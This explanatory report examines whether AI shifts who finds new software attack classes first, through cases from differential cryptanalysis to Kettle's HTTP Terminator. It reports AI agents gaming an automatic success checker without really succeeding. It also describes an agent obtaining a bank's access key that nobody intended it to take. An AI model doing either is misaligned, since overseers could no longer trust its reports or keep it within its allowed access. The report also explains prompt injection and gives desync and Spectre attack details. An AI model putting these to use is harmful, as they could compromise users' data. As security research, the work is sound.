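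Since April 2026 Big Sleep has also reviewed each day's changes to Chrome's V8 component, without needing an earlier flaw as a starting point. Groß shows that its results depend heavily on what one counts. In six months Big Sleep filed 441 bug reports and Google's fuzzer filed 316. When he counted only reports labelled as vulnerabilities, the fuzzer led 178 to 95. Big Sleep came out slightly ahead only when he also excluded duplicates and reports that did not lead to a fix.

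Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes an AI system that can draw on every publicly catalogued Chrome flaw and the entire history of changes to the code, so it can in effect look for variants of past flaws across the whole browser. Google runs its models over the code several times because results vary between runs and between models. One of the flaws they found had been in the code for more than 13 years. It would have let an attacker who had taken over one part of Chrome trick the rest into reading files on the user's computer.

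Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that AI has made it much easier "to find variants of known problems". The jump shows that defenders had been far from finding all the flaws in known classes, even in a program that Google had been testing heavily for years. The number of flaws found in the next few versions will indicate whether they are close now.

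The AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI could find and fix software flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it over two years and held the final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' systems had to find and patch them. Between them, the finalists found most of the planted flaws and patched most of those they found. They also found some flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. But organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, so such a contest measures how well AI deals with known attack classes.

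### From one flaw to a whole class

The best evidence that defenders can shut down a known class comes from Chrome. About half of its known exploitable bugs used to be "use-after-free" flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. The JScript flaws belonged to the same family. In 2022 Google introduced MiraclePtr, a change to how Chrome refers to memory that stops attackers from exploiting many of these flaws, including ones nobody has found. Most of Chrome's memory corruption zero-days in 2021 were use-after-free flaws, but in 2023 none were, for the first time since Google began keeping track.

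Chrome had only eight zero-days in 2023, so luck may have played a part. Attackers kept using the class elsewhere, and in 2025 it was still one of the main ways into browsers and operating systems. Google is now extending the protection to more of Chrome's code. Defenders can apparently close off a class in one product if they are willing to rebuild parts of it, but they have to repeat the work for every other product.

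Variant analysis and defenses like MiraclePtr both start from known flaws. Google could build MiraclePtr because it had seen hundreds of use-after-free flaws, but its collection of past Chrome flaws contains nothing from an undiscovered class. Charrier and colleagues add that makers have particular trouble detecting flaws in a product's design, because the software is doing what its designers intended. Many new classes are likely to begin with a design flaw.

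Defenders can reply that they may learn about much more than close variants from a single flaw, if they describe its cause broadly enough. In 2014 Mateusz Jurczyk of Project Zero reported a flaw in FreeType, a program that draws fonts on the screen. FreeType could miscalculate the size of an image inside a font and set aside too little memory for it. Its developers added a check on the image's size. Six years later, Project Zero caught attackers exploiting another flaw in the same function. FreeType was now shortening the image's width and height to 16-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 65,535, so a width of 65,537 became 1. It set aside memory for the smaller size and then copied in the full image.

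The narrow lesson of the 2014 flaw was that FreeType should check the result of one calculation. A broader lesson, that it should check any number from an untrusted file before using it, would have covered the 2020 flaw as well. The broadest was that programmers should not write font software in a language that allows such mistakes. Google has since reached that conclusion and is using Rust to replace the parts of Chrome where flaws have clustered, including code that handles fonts and images. Acting on a broader lesson protects against more undiscovered flaws, but it also takes more work. Even the broadest lesson here concerns memory corruption, a very old class of flaw.

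A broad enough repair can also help against unknown kinds of attack. In 2019 Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero presented flaws in Apple's iMessage that let an attacker take over a phone without any action by its owner. Apple responded by changing the design to isolate the handling of incoming messages from the rest of the phone. It also slowed down repeated attempts, so that some attacks that had taken minutes would take hours or days. The slowdown hinders any attack that depends on many attempts, whichever flaw it uses. Attackers still got in through iMessage in 2021, but they needed an exploit as elaborate as FORCEDENTRY.

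Generalising from one flaw can reveal a new class of flaw only if someone finds a flaw that doesn't fit the existing classes and then looks for other systems that rely on the assumption behind it. An AI that compares each flaw with a catalogue of past mistakes may assign it to the most similar known class and miss what is new about it. A researcher who recognises the assumption can start looking for variants in other products the same day, and so can an attacker who reads about the discovery.

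## Who found earlier attack classes first

Six well-documented discoveries give some idea of who tends to notice a false assumption first and how much it helps them. Four are new attack classes. The other two, Flame's forged signature and FORCEDENTRY, are techniques that attackers invented within publicly known classes.

### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between its cash machines and a central computer. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became a US national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds using a secret key. An attacker who tries to trace a single message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because each round mixes in more of the unknown key.

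Differential cryptanalysis gets around this by following two messages at once. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way, gets the target to encrypt both, and tracks only the difference between them. The same key bits go into both messages, so they cancel out:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

Here *a* and *b* are bits in the same position in the two messages, *k* is a bit of the key, and ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The attacker still has to predict how the difference changes as it passes through the lookup tables DES uses in each round, but some changes are more likely than others. When a pair of messages comes out with the predicted difference, the attacker can work out part of the key.

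Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and DES's other designers at IBM had known this method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. A prediction about a single table would come true at most a quarter of the time, and an attacker would have to predict at least 1.6 tables per round on average, or about 19 over the 12 or so rounds that matter. If the tables behave independently, which Coppersmith admits is a simplification, the whole prediction would come true at most once in 4^19 tries, or about 275 billion. The best attack known when he wrote required the victim's own machine to encrypt far more messages than that, about 160 trillion, all chosen by the attacker.

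IBM kept the method secret. After talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), it decided that explaining the design would reveal a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so reduce some of America's lead in cryptography. According to a summary by SolarSPELL, an offline library, the journalist Steven Levy reports that the NSA asked for the secrecy. Outsiders, who could see the tables but not the reasons for them, suspected a hidden trapdoor.

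Public researchers began to catch up in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started work on the method that year, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir presented it as a new type of attack that could break a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They had nearly finished a book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, when Coppersmith told them that his team had known about the method all along.

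IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis 14 to 16 years before anyone published it. It is not publicly known whether the NSA or anyone else used it to read other people's messages during that time. DES resisted the attack from the day it became a standard, but NTT's designers didn't know about it, so they could hardly defend FEAL against it.

### SQL injection, 1998

The first known public description of SQL injection, which makes a database run a visitor's text as a command, appeared on Christmas Day 1998. A hacker who called himself rain.forest.puppy published it in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article in the online magazine *Phrack*. He wrote that a colleague had already told Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. The two had tested only one Microsoft database, and they asked readers whether products from Oracle and others had the same weakness, which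 would help show whether it was a one-off bug or a class. The article also included advice on protection, such as checking that a number really is a number and, best of all, not building raw commands from visitors' text.

Tom Cross of IBM said in eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (December 2009) that criminals had learned to use SQL injection broadly only in the previous year or year and a half, which fits the mass attack on web servers in 2008. Defenders therefore had about ten years to protect themselves between the publication of the attack class and its broad criminal use. For the second half of that time they had a reliable remedy in parameterised queries, which are based on prepared statements. MySQL, a popular database, introduced prepared statements in 2004.

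They did not make good use of the time. In 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p used SQL injection to attack MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) reports that the attack affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people. SQL injection still came second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before.

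The remedy works, but a great many programmers have to adopt it, because it protects only the programs that use it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI blame the companies that employ these programmers. Their *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) urges executives to order a formal code review and to give programmers tools that make the safe way of writing a query the default. Specialists had been calling SQL injection "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

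### Flame's forged signature, 2010

Windows installs an update only if it carries a valid digital signature. Computers sign a document's hash rather than the whole document. The hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from the document. If two different documents have the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues showed in 2004 how to produce collisions for MD5, a formula that much of the internet relied on. They used a form of differential cryptanalysis, a technique that had long been public. The colliding documents could differ only in a stretch of random-looking data, so the danger seemed remote at first. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues removed this limit, allowing the two documents to begin with different, meaningful text. The next year he and others used the improved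 attack to forge a certificate that could have made fake versions of secure websites appear genuine. Microsoft and several governments responded by banning new MD5 signatures on such certificates from January 2009.

Microsoft overlooked one of its own licensing services, which kept signing certificates with MD5. In February 2010, the makers of Flame, a spying program whose victims were mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, got this service to sign a harmless-looking certificate with the same fingerprint as one they had forged. The forged certificate let Flame spread between computers disguised as a Windows update. Investigators announced the discovery of Flame on 28 May 2012. Within a week, Microsoft had cancelled every certificate connected with the licensing service, according to its *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012).

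Stevens, who worked at CWI, a Dutch research institute, examined the forgery and found an unpublished form of his own attack, not the published one he had expected. He thought the forgers might have been developing it before June 2009, when he and his colleagues released the code for their own attack.

Fillinger and Stevens found signs that Flame's forgers had real expertise, but none that their techniques were better than public ones, even though investigators were nearly certain that one or more states had made Flame. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, they reconstructed much of the attack from the one surviving certificate. They estimate that each collision took about 40,000 hours on a single processor core, some 27 times as much computing as the best published method needed.

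Flame's makers were therefore the first to find this form of the attack, and they kept it secret for more than two years. But the attack class was public, and so was the remedy, which was to stop using MD5. Stevens points out that from June 2009 onwards, any knowledgeable attacker could have used his published code to forge the same kind of certificate.

### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017

When a processor guesses wrongly about what a program will do next, it throws away the results, but any data it fetched along the way stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can tell what is in the cache by timing how long data takes to load. In a Spectre attack, the attacker induces a wrong guess during which the processor reads a secret bit and fetches one of two items, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. The attacker then times how long both items take to load, and the one that loads faster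 reveals the bit. Using this method with an ordinary user's privileges, Horn (2018) read protected memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. Meltdown uses a related effect to let any program read the operating system's own memory.

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the Spectre and Meltdown flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Spectre and Meltdown*, a second group found Spectre independently, and two more found Meltdown. Intel told one of these teams, from Graz in Austria, that it was the fourth to report the new kind of attack within months, according to a *Wired* article that Gruber (2018) quotes. Paul Kocher, who helped find Spectre, called the timing "a crazy coincidence" and saw no reason why someone could not have found the flaws years earlier. Communications of the ACM noted that the processor features behind them date from the 1990s.

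*Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (Fogh, 2018) offers a better explanation than coincidence. Fogh nearly found Meltdown while working in the evenings after his day job, and published a failed attempt in July 2017. He compares processor research to mapping unknown country. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they see much the same frontier and tend to explore the same places. Around 2005, researchers had shown that the cache could leak information. In 2013 others noticed that a processor does much of the work of reading forbidden memory before it blocks the read, and in 2016 another group extracted information from the processor's guesses. By the end of that year, Fogh writes, published work surrounded Meltdown, though most researchers still doubted that there was anything in the gap.

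This is the clearest case of equally capable searchers finding the same new class, but it is only partly good news for defenders. A spy agency's researchers could have read the same papers. If one secret team had been as likely to find the class first as each of the four that reported it, that team would have had a one in five chance of beating them all, and nobody would have heard about it. On their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, the researchers say "We don't know" whether anyone had used the flaws in real attacks, because an attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, reports that a month after the announcement a testing organisation had collected almost 140 files related to the flaws and believed most of them were demonstrations.

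Horn's report gave the makers seven months to prepare fixes before the news came out in early January 2018, a week earlier than planned. Operating systems could block Meltdown fairly cleanly, but Spectre has been much harder to eliminate. One common protection clears the processor's stored predictions before sensitive code runs, but always leaves a tiny gap between the clearing and the code. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past computer processor defenses* describes how two researchers, Trujillo and Yan, exploited that gap in 2026. They set a timer to make the processor pause for a routine task during the gap, which contaminated its predictions again. According to Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026), the attack read secret memory on fully protected Intel and AMD chips with 92% accuracy, although the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. The researchers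 had told both companies in February.

Not every new report calls for new defenses. In April 2026, AMD (2026) told another group that its existing Spectre advice still worked against their method. But more than eight years after Spectre was announced, defenders have not fully closed this attack class, even though they probably found it before attackers did.

### FORCEDENTRY, 2021

FORCEDENTRY began with an integer overflow in the iPhone's code for decoding JBIG2, an old format for scanned documents. To exploit such a flaw, an attacker usually still needs to do some calculation during the attack, such as finding where things are in the phone's memory. This is easy in a browser, because a web page can include a program, but an image decoder does not run programs.

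The attackers behind FORCEDENTRY built a small computer out of instructions in a JBIG2 image file. Such a file can tell the decoder to combine two parts of a picture with simple logical operations, such as "black only if both are black". Engineers build computer circuits from the same operations, and the overflow let the attackers apply them to memory outside the picture. Samuel Groß and Ian Beer of Project Zero found that the file used more than 70,000 of these instructions, and that the resulting computer could add and compare numbers and search the phone's memory. Stone writes that people had heard for years about attackers taking over iPhones through iMessage without a tap from the owner, and that this was finally a public example.

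Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found the exploit on a Saudi activist's phone and attributed it to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. Citizen Lab traced the exploit's use back to at least February 2021. Apple released a fix that September, less than a week after Citizen Lab sent it the files.

Building a computer out of image operations was a new exploitation technique, not a new attack class. Nobody outside had thought of it, so in one sense it was the kind of surprise that people fear from a superhuman hacker. But a class is defined by the mistake that lets attackers in, and a technique is what they do once they have found an example of that mistake. The mistake here was a number too large for the space set aside for it, and a programmer who had checked that number would have stopped the whole attack without having thought of the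 computer. No such routine repair would have stopped Spectre, because the processors had no ordinary bug to repair.

Flame passes the same test, since a company that had really stopped signing with MD5 would have been safe from a collision attack it had never seen. This is limited comfort, though, because a new technique can turn a flaw that looked almost useless into a way to take over a phone, and defenders who fix the most dangerous-looking flaws first may not have fixed that one yet.

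### Prompt injection, 2022

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is meant to process as one continuous text. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in that material. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the owner's other messages to a stranger, and follow it. As in SQL injection, the system treats untrusted text as a command.

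Preamble, a small AI security company, says it reported prompt injection privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly in September, and the next day the programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection. In early 2023, other researchers showed that an attacker without direct access to the model can put instructions on a web page that the model will read. There is no sign that attackers knew of the class before researchers did. They would have had little use for it, because few language models could yet read private messages or take actions on someone's behalf.

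In 2026, developers train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text and add filters for such instructions. This makes attacks fail more often but does not stop them. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a single attempt succeeded about one time in 20, while attackers who had ten attempts got through about one time in three. Developers can also keep an assistant that reads untrusted text away from secrets and powerful tools. That works better but makes the assistant much less useful.

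Developers have no general counterpart of the parameterised query for language models, because a model reads everything together and has to infer from the meaning which parts to follow. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as completely as they can SQL injection.

### The six cases compared

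| Class or technique | First known finder | Earlier secret use | Time to protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis (class) | IBM's designers, by 1974 | IBM and the NSA kept it secret for 14 years or more; use in attacks unknown | None needed for DES; other ciphers had to wait until about 1990 |
| SQL injection (class) | rain.forest.puppy and a colleague, 1998 | None known | Six years to a reliable remedy; many programs still lack it |
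| Flame's MD5 collision (technique) | Flame's makers, by February 2010 | More than two years | Over two years from the forgery, eight from the first public collisions |
| Spectre and Meltdown (class) | Jann Horn, by June 2017 | None known, but it would leave few traces | Seven months to the announcement; Spectre protections still incomplete in 2026 |
| FORCEDENTRY (technique) | Its makers, by February 2021 | At least seven months | Under a week once Apple had the files |
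| Prompt injection (class) | Preamble, by its own account, in May 2022 | None known | No complete remedy |

The six cases in the table were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show that defenders find two thirds of new classes first, or any other fraction. The table also undercounts secret discoveries, since it would omit a class that a spy agency found in 2005 and never disclosed. The cases are more useful for testing general claims about who finds new classes first and what happens afterward.

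#### Researchers often publish first

As far as anyone knows, public researchers were the first to find SQL injection, Spectre and Meltdown, and prompt injection. They had also demonstrated MD5 collisions years before Flame. IBM's designers were defenders too, though they worked in secret. Attackers were the inventors in two cases, but they didn't need a new class in either, which agrees with Stone's finding that only two of the zero-days from 2021 were novel.

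One reason is probably that a researcher can build a career on a new class, while an attacker only needs something that works. But the record also overstates researchers' lead, because they date and announce their discoveries and attackers don't. The first *known* finder will therefore usually be a researcher, even if attackers quite often find the class sooner. The two classes that attackers are known to have found first were discovered only because somebody caught them in use.

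#### States can keep a discovery secret for years

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer than Flame's collision attack, perhaps because of how each was used. IBM's designers could apply their knowledge in private, and the only evidence outsiders could find was some oddly well-chosen tables. Flame, however, had to run on its victims' computers. Fillinger and Stevens think its makers' careful choice of targets helped it escape notice for years, but investigators eventually obtained a copy.

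Neither secret was safe from independent discovery. Biham and Shamir found what IBM had found without relying on a leak, and Stevens published a better attack than Flame's before anyone knew Flame existed. Secrecy delayed discovery, and AI that finds weaknesses in cryptography could shorten that delay for secrets that protect people as well as those that threaten them.

#### Being first has often not prevented attacks

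SQL injection and MD5 are the clearest examples. In both cases, researchers had published the danger and a remedy existed, but attackers succeeded years later against organisations that had not applied it everywhere. Microsoft had banned MD5 from the certificates it worried about, but attackers exploited one service it had overlooked. FORCEDENTRY does not test the claim, because attackers found it first.

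Spectre may be a counterexample, since early searches found demonstrations rather than attacks. The seven months of preparation partly explain this. But criminals also had easier ways to steal a password than timing a processor's memory, so the lack of attacks in those searches is weak evidence that the protections worked.

DES is the one clear success. IBM knew about the attack before anybody depended on the cipher, so it could build protection into the design, and no bank had to install a fix. In every other case where defenders were first, millions of programs or chips were already in use, or developers kept building new systems without a remedy. IBM also protected only its own product. Anyone who designed a cipher between 1974 and 1988 without knowing the secret had to rely on luck to pick tables that resisted the attack.

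## Whether AI can invent new attack techniques

As far as anyone knows, people made all six of those discoveries without AI. By 2026 AI had found thousands of individual flaws, but specialists still disagreed about whether it could invent a new kind of attack. The most thorough attempt to find out is the HTTP Terminator, an AI system that invents attack techniques and tries them on real websites. James Kettle built it and presented the results in August 2026. He is the director of research at PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites.

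Kettle expected sceptics to say that whatever the system found was already known. He therefore aimed it at request desynchronisation, or "desync", the type of attack he knew best. He had studied it for four years and given four major conference talks about it, so he was likely to notice if somebody had already published a supposedly new idea.

### How one visitor's data reaches another

When a browser requests a page, many websites receive the request on a front-end server, which forwards it to the back-end server that prepares the page. The front end sends all visitors' requests one after another over a shared connection. In HTTP/1.1, an old but still common version of the web's communication rules, the back end has to use the text of each request to work out where that request ends.

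An attacker can write an ambiguous request that the two servers interpret differently. The front end treats it as one long request, while the back end treats it as a short request followed by the beginning of another. The back end then joins this leftover text to whatever arrives next, which is probably a request from a different visitor.

The attacker has now altered a stranger's request. A more damaging version, response queue poisoning, makes the back end send an extra response. Later responses go to the wrong people, and the attacker may receive a page meant for another user, often with the credentials that keep that user logged in. Kettle calls an input that makes the servers disagree a "trigger", and his system mostly looked for new triggers.

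### Thirty thousand ideas from 138 documents

The HTTP Terminator follows Kettle's own four-stage working method. He calls the stages ideation (thinking of possible techniques), evaluation (finding out which work), weaponisation (turning a working technique into a demonstrated attack on a particular website) and cascade (using each discovery to look for more).

To generate ideas, Kettle first asked a language model for new ways to confuse web servers. He avoided the usual names for desync in the hope of getting original answers, but he rarely got any. Many of the suggestions looked like copies of his own published work. A few were old but so obscure that a newcomer might have mistaken them for discoveries, so claims of novelty from people who know a subject less well should be treated with care. Kettle saw no point in asking the same question 10,000 times, because he would not have got 10,000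 different ideas.

The approach that worked gave the model different material each time. The internet's technical standards (RFCs) set out in detail how servers should behave, and researchers have long read them for ideas because a programmer may have misapplied any of the rules. The system cut 138 standards for the web and email into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences, and the model proposed one to five triggers for each fragment. After the system removed duplicates, 30,000 triggers remained.

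The fragments were short because Kettle had found that models' output stays close to whatever they have just read. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, considered it one of his most interesting observations that more context can make a model less creative. Giving an AI a large collection of old flaws may therefore be a poor way to find new attack classes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers experimenting with a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities to make a model examine code more like an expert. Such a collection probably helps an AI find more flaws of the kinds it contains, but it may draw the AI's attention away from other kinds.

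### Rediscovering an unpublished technique

Kettle also tested whether a model could come up with a technique that he had invented but never published, so that no model could have learned it from his papers. The technique shows how a front-end server alters requests on their way to the back end. Almost all servers reject a request if its headers, the lines of information at the top, are too long. If the front end changes a header, the length usually changes too. A tester can therefore measure the change by checking how much text fits before the back end rejects the request.

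| What Kettle gave the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A general question about detecting such changes | 0% |
| A narrower question that ruled out one common but weak answer | 5% |
| The same approach with a hint added | 0% |
| A hint, with newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The hint was an older trick that had led Kettle to the technique. It compared a server's response times for a website name of the maximum length and one slightly too long. The earlier models focused on the timing and missed the more general idea of using a limit to measure something. The newer models identified that idea far more often, and the change happened within a single research project.

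Even a 5% success rate is useful to someone who can ask repeatedly and check the answers. If attempts are independent, 14 of them give an even chance of at least one success, and 59 give a 95% chance. At a 30% success rate, two attempts give an even chance and nine give about a 96% chance. Two sides that asked the same model the same question would both have this technique almost immediately.

However, Kettle already knew the answer when he chose the question and the hint. Someone who did not know it would have struggled to decide which weak answers to rule out, or which of hundreds of older tricks to offer as inspiration. The test therefore measures how well a model can find a technique after an expert has narrowed the search. It also covers only one technique, and Kettle does not say how many attempts he ran, so the percentages are rough.

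### Trying the ideas on 30,000 websites

Thinking of 30,000 triggers is of little use without a way to tell which ones work, so the system tested them on 30,000 websites whose owners had authorised testing, mostly through bug bounty programmes. It ran day and night but sent each site less than one request per second.

To test a possible trigger, the system first sends a website an ordinary request that always gets the same response. It then sends the trigger through a separate connection and repeats the ordinary request. If the response changes, the trigger has probably contaminated that unrelated request. A second round of tests checks whether the effect matches a known type of desync.

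The first test does not depend on what the changed response looks like, so it can detect types of desync that Kettle does not know about. A test for only the known types would have been easier to interpret but would have missed new ones.

The system found about 700 vulnerable websites, or a little over 2% of those it tried. More than 200 of them, including an American bank's, were vulnerable to the same technique, which came from a sentence in an old web standard about a special format for responses. Kettle writes that he would never have paid much attention to that sentence, because it had nothing to do with requests and he had never seen that type of header cause a desync. The AI proposed putting the format's label on a request. Its original, more elaborate proposal did not work on any website, but a simpler version with the same label worked on servers from several makers.

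Other triggers achieved much less. One worked on only one website, which seemed to route its traffic through two large companies' systems in an unusual arrangement. By Kettle's standard, the trigger that exposed 200 websites is a real discovery, but one that works on a single site might be just a one-off bug.

### Turning a trigger into an attack

An attacker who finds that a website mixes up requests still has much work to do before stealing anybody's data. For this weaponisation stage, Kettle gave AI agents the tool he uses himself, and at first they were very bad at it. Even the best models made mistakes he associates with poorly trained beginners. For example, a browser is allowed to send several requests in a row and receive several responses, but the agents took this normal behaviour as proof of a vulnerability. Better instructions did not help.

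Kettle made progress when he had ordinary program code, instead of the agents, check whether the agents had succeeded. The agents then found ways to satisfy the code without succeeding, such as describing the supposed victim's response in terms that also matched the attacker's own. He blocked these loopholes as they appeared, and eventually the system produced no false alarms.

The same combination of AI ideas and automatic checks produced a new technique. Response queue poisoning often fails because the front end notices the extra response too early and closes the connection. The only known remedy was to send a huge number of requests and hope the timing worked once. An agent suggested sixteen improvements, and the system tried each one on every target. One worked, and Kettle named it the dangling-byte technique. The attacker withholds the last piece of a hidden request, so the back end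 produces the extra response only when a victim's request arrives and completes it. This removed the timing problem on many kinds of server.

While the system was preparing a demonstration against another bank, it obtained one of the bank's long-lived access keys, which nobody had intended. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) traces the flaws behind the break-ins to widely used products from BeyondTrust, Citrix and the Apache project.

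### How one discovery led to another

Kettle thinks the cascade matters most. It began when a bug in his testing software garbled one of the AI's proposals, and the resulting request made an investment website leak part of its memory. He realised that the system was provoking many kinds of dangerous behaviour but ignoring everything except desyncs, so he added a detector for responses that looked odd in other ways.

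The detector soon flagged a website that answered one request with two different responses, which Kettle calls response forking. In theory, this could let an attacker receive other people's pages even when the two servers agree about the length of every request. However, the attack did not work on that website, and he has not proved it on any other. When he improved the detector to look for a better example, he instead found a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, which its developers have since fixed.

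Kettle directed every step of that chain, so he next tried to automate it. His system gave an AI the evidence for each finding and the fragment of text that had inspired it, then prompted it for possible explanations and what else they might imply. The AI made useful small connections but struggled with larger ones that Kettle could see. Telling it to think bigger helped a little. Two of its suggestions are leads that nobody has yet turned into a practical attack, and one became what Kettle considers one of the project's most significant discoveries.

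#### Shared-parser confusion

This idea came from the trigger that had worked on more than 200 websites. Oddly, a label meant for responses had affected a request. The AI suggested that the servers used the same parser for requests and responses. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of incoming data, and one that handles both may apply a rule to the wrong kind of message. In some runs, the AI also observed that attackers might be able to exploit any feature for handling responses by sending a request.

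Kettle saw that this applied far beyond desync. Security testers had concentrated on features meant for requests, but now features meant for responses could be attacked too. The idea also explained why some servers obeyed an instruction to set a cookie when it arrived in a request, which had puzzled him because that instruction belongs in responses. He named the idea shared-parser confusion. The closest earlier work he found was a 2024 attack on the Apache web server by the researcher Orange Tsai, who had not extended the idea to other makers' servers.

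### Where the results stand on the ladder of novelty

Kettle's results occupy several rungs of the ladder that runs from one more example of a known class up to a new principle.

| Result | Place on the ladder | Who found and confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 vulnerable websites | Instances of a known class | The system |
| Many new triggers | New techniques within a known class | The system |
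| Dangling-byte technique | New technique within a known class | The system |
| Servers that misread a request when it states its length twice | New technique within a known class | The system, after people fixed its testing software |
| Response forking | Perhaps a new class of desync, but unproven | The system provoked it and Kettle worked out what it was |
| Shared-parser confusion | Probably a new class | The system proposed it and Kettle recognised and checked it |

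Kettle credits the HTTP Terminator with inventing and proving the technique that involves stating a length twice, but people played a larger part than that suggests. The system had produced such requests months earlier, but a bug in the testing software broke them all before they reached a website, so it had no evidence that they worked. Kettle noticed the behaviour by chance on a server belonging to Meta, and two colleagues used it to attack a login server before the system had attacked anything with it. Kettle found and fixed the bug only after that, and the system then found many vulnerable sites by itself.

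PortSwigger calls shared-parser confusion "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". It meets the definition of an attack class because it has a single underlying cause and the first examples involved servers from unrelated makers. But those examples were all desync attacks, so it is too early to tell how much else the class covers. Kettle expects it to yield many more attacks over the coming years. If these are of several kinds, shared-parser confusion would belong on the top rung, next to speculative execution.

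He also writes that neither he nor the system would have discovered it alone. The AI produced the crucial sentence among thousands of others, and it took someone with years of experience to recognize its value. Attackers and defenders with the same AI may therefore make different discoveries, depending on who reads its output. The security podcast Risky Business concluded that AI can do original research, but that nobody should expect a single prompt to produce an army of robot hackers.

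This need for an expert may not last. The newest models Kettle used were much better than their predecessors at acting on a hint, and later models may also learn to recognise the value of an idea. The advantage would then depend less on which side employs the better researchers and more on which side runs the system longer.

### Which side automatic evaluation favours

The project's most general lesson is that what a system like this can discover depends on its automatic evaluation. False alarms make real discoveries hard to find, and a test that is too narrow limits the system to what its designer expected. Kettle advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose a subject in which automatic evaluation is extremely difficult.

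In attacks like desync, criminals have the advantage that they can try their ideas on every combination of servers connected to the internet, whereas honest researchers can test only systems whose owners allow it. This matters because the flaw lies in the combination of two servers, which often come from different companies, so a maker can test its own product carefully and still miss the problem. Kettle warns that an AI that reads one server's code will readily produce original ideas that fail in every realistic arrangement. One flaw in BeyondTrust's products was exploitable only behind a front end that forwarded an unusual type of request, and the HTTP Terminator came across such an arrangement by luck.

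Defenders can safely test triggers faster than attackers can. The HTTP Terminator could eventually try more than a billion triggers on each website by altering and combining them. At one request per second, that would take over 30 years, and an attacker who went much faster would risk setting off alarms or crashing the site. A company that tested a private copy of its own servers at 10,000 requests per second could try a billion triggers in little more than a day. The company could also read both servers' internal records, while an outsider has to guess from the responses what happened between them.

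Defenders can also test for outcomes that must never happen, instead of for known attacks. Kettle's test, for example, checks that one visitor's request does not affect another's. A processor maker could similarly store a known secret in protected memory and let an AI try to recover it with any program it can write. This might have revealed Spectre to someone who had never thought of speculative execution as a danger. Attackers can run the same test on a processor they have bought, so the maker gains most by testing before the processor goes on sale.

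Rules like these are hard to write for everything a system should protect. An attacker needs a reliable test for only one kind of harm, such as whether a stranger's password has appeared on the screen, but a defender needs a test for every kind and will miss any harm that nobody thought to write a rule for. With automatic evaluation, defenders therefore still have to foresee each kind of harm, but not each attack that could cause it. This is a somewhat smaller problem, because there are probably far fewer kinds of harm than ways of causing them.

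Defenders have an even better remedy for desync, which is to use HTTP/2 or later between the two servers, because these versions separate requests much more clearly. Kettle had recommended this a year before he presented the HTTP Terminator, and organisations that followed his advice were protected against desync triggers that nobody had yet invented. Many had not followed it, and the publication both helped and endangered them, because Kettle released the whole system and its most effective triggers to everyone.

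### What kinds of flaw AI has found for defenders

No other project has produced such a detailed record of how an AI arrived at its ideas. Most of the remaining evidence consists of individual flaws. Anthropic says that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them, across every major operating system and web browser. In *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity*, the blogger brontosaurusrex (2026) quotes Carlini and colleagues as saying that the flaws were often subtle and that many were ten or twenty years old.

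The long-hidden flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD were of familiar kinds, and Mozilla thought an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it saw in Firefox. The weaknesses AI has since found in cryptography may be more original, but outsiders cannot yet judge them because the laboratories have restricted access to the details.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work. Its security skill came from general training in programming, reasoning and working independently. Any laboratory that builds a model good enough at programming may therefore also make it good at finding security flaws, even unintentionally, and some of those laboratories give their models away.

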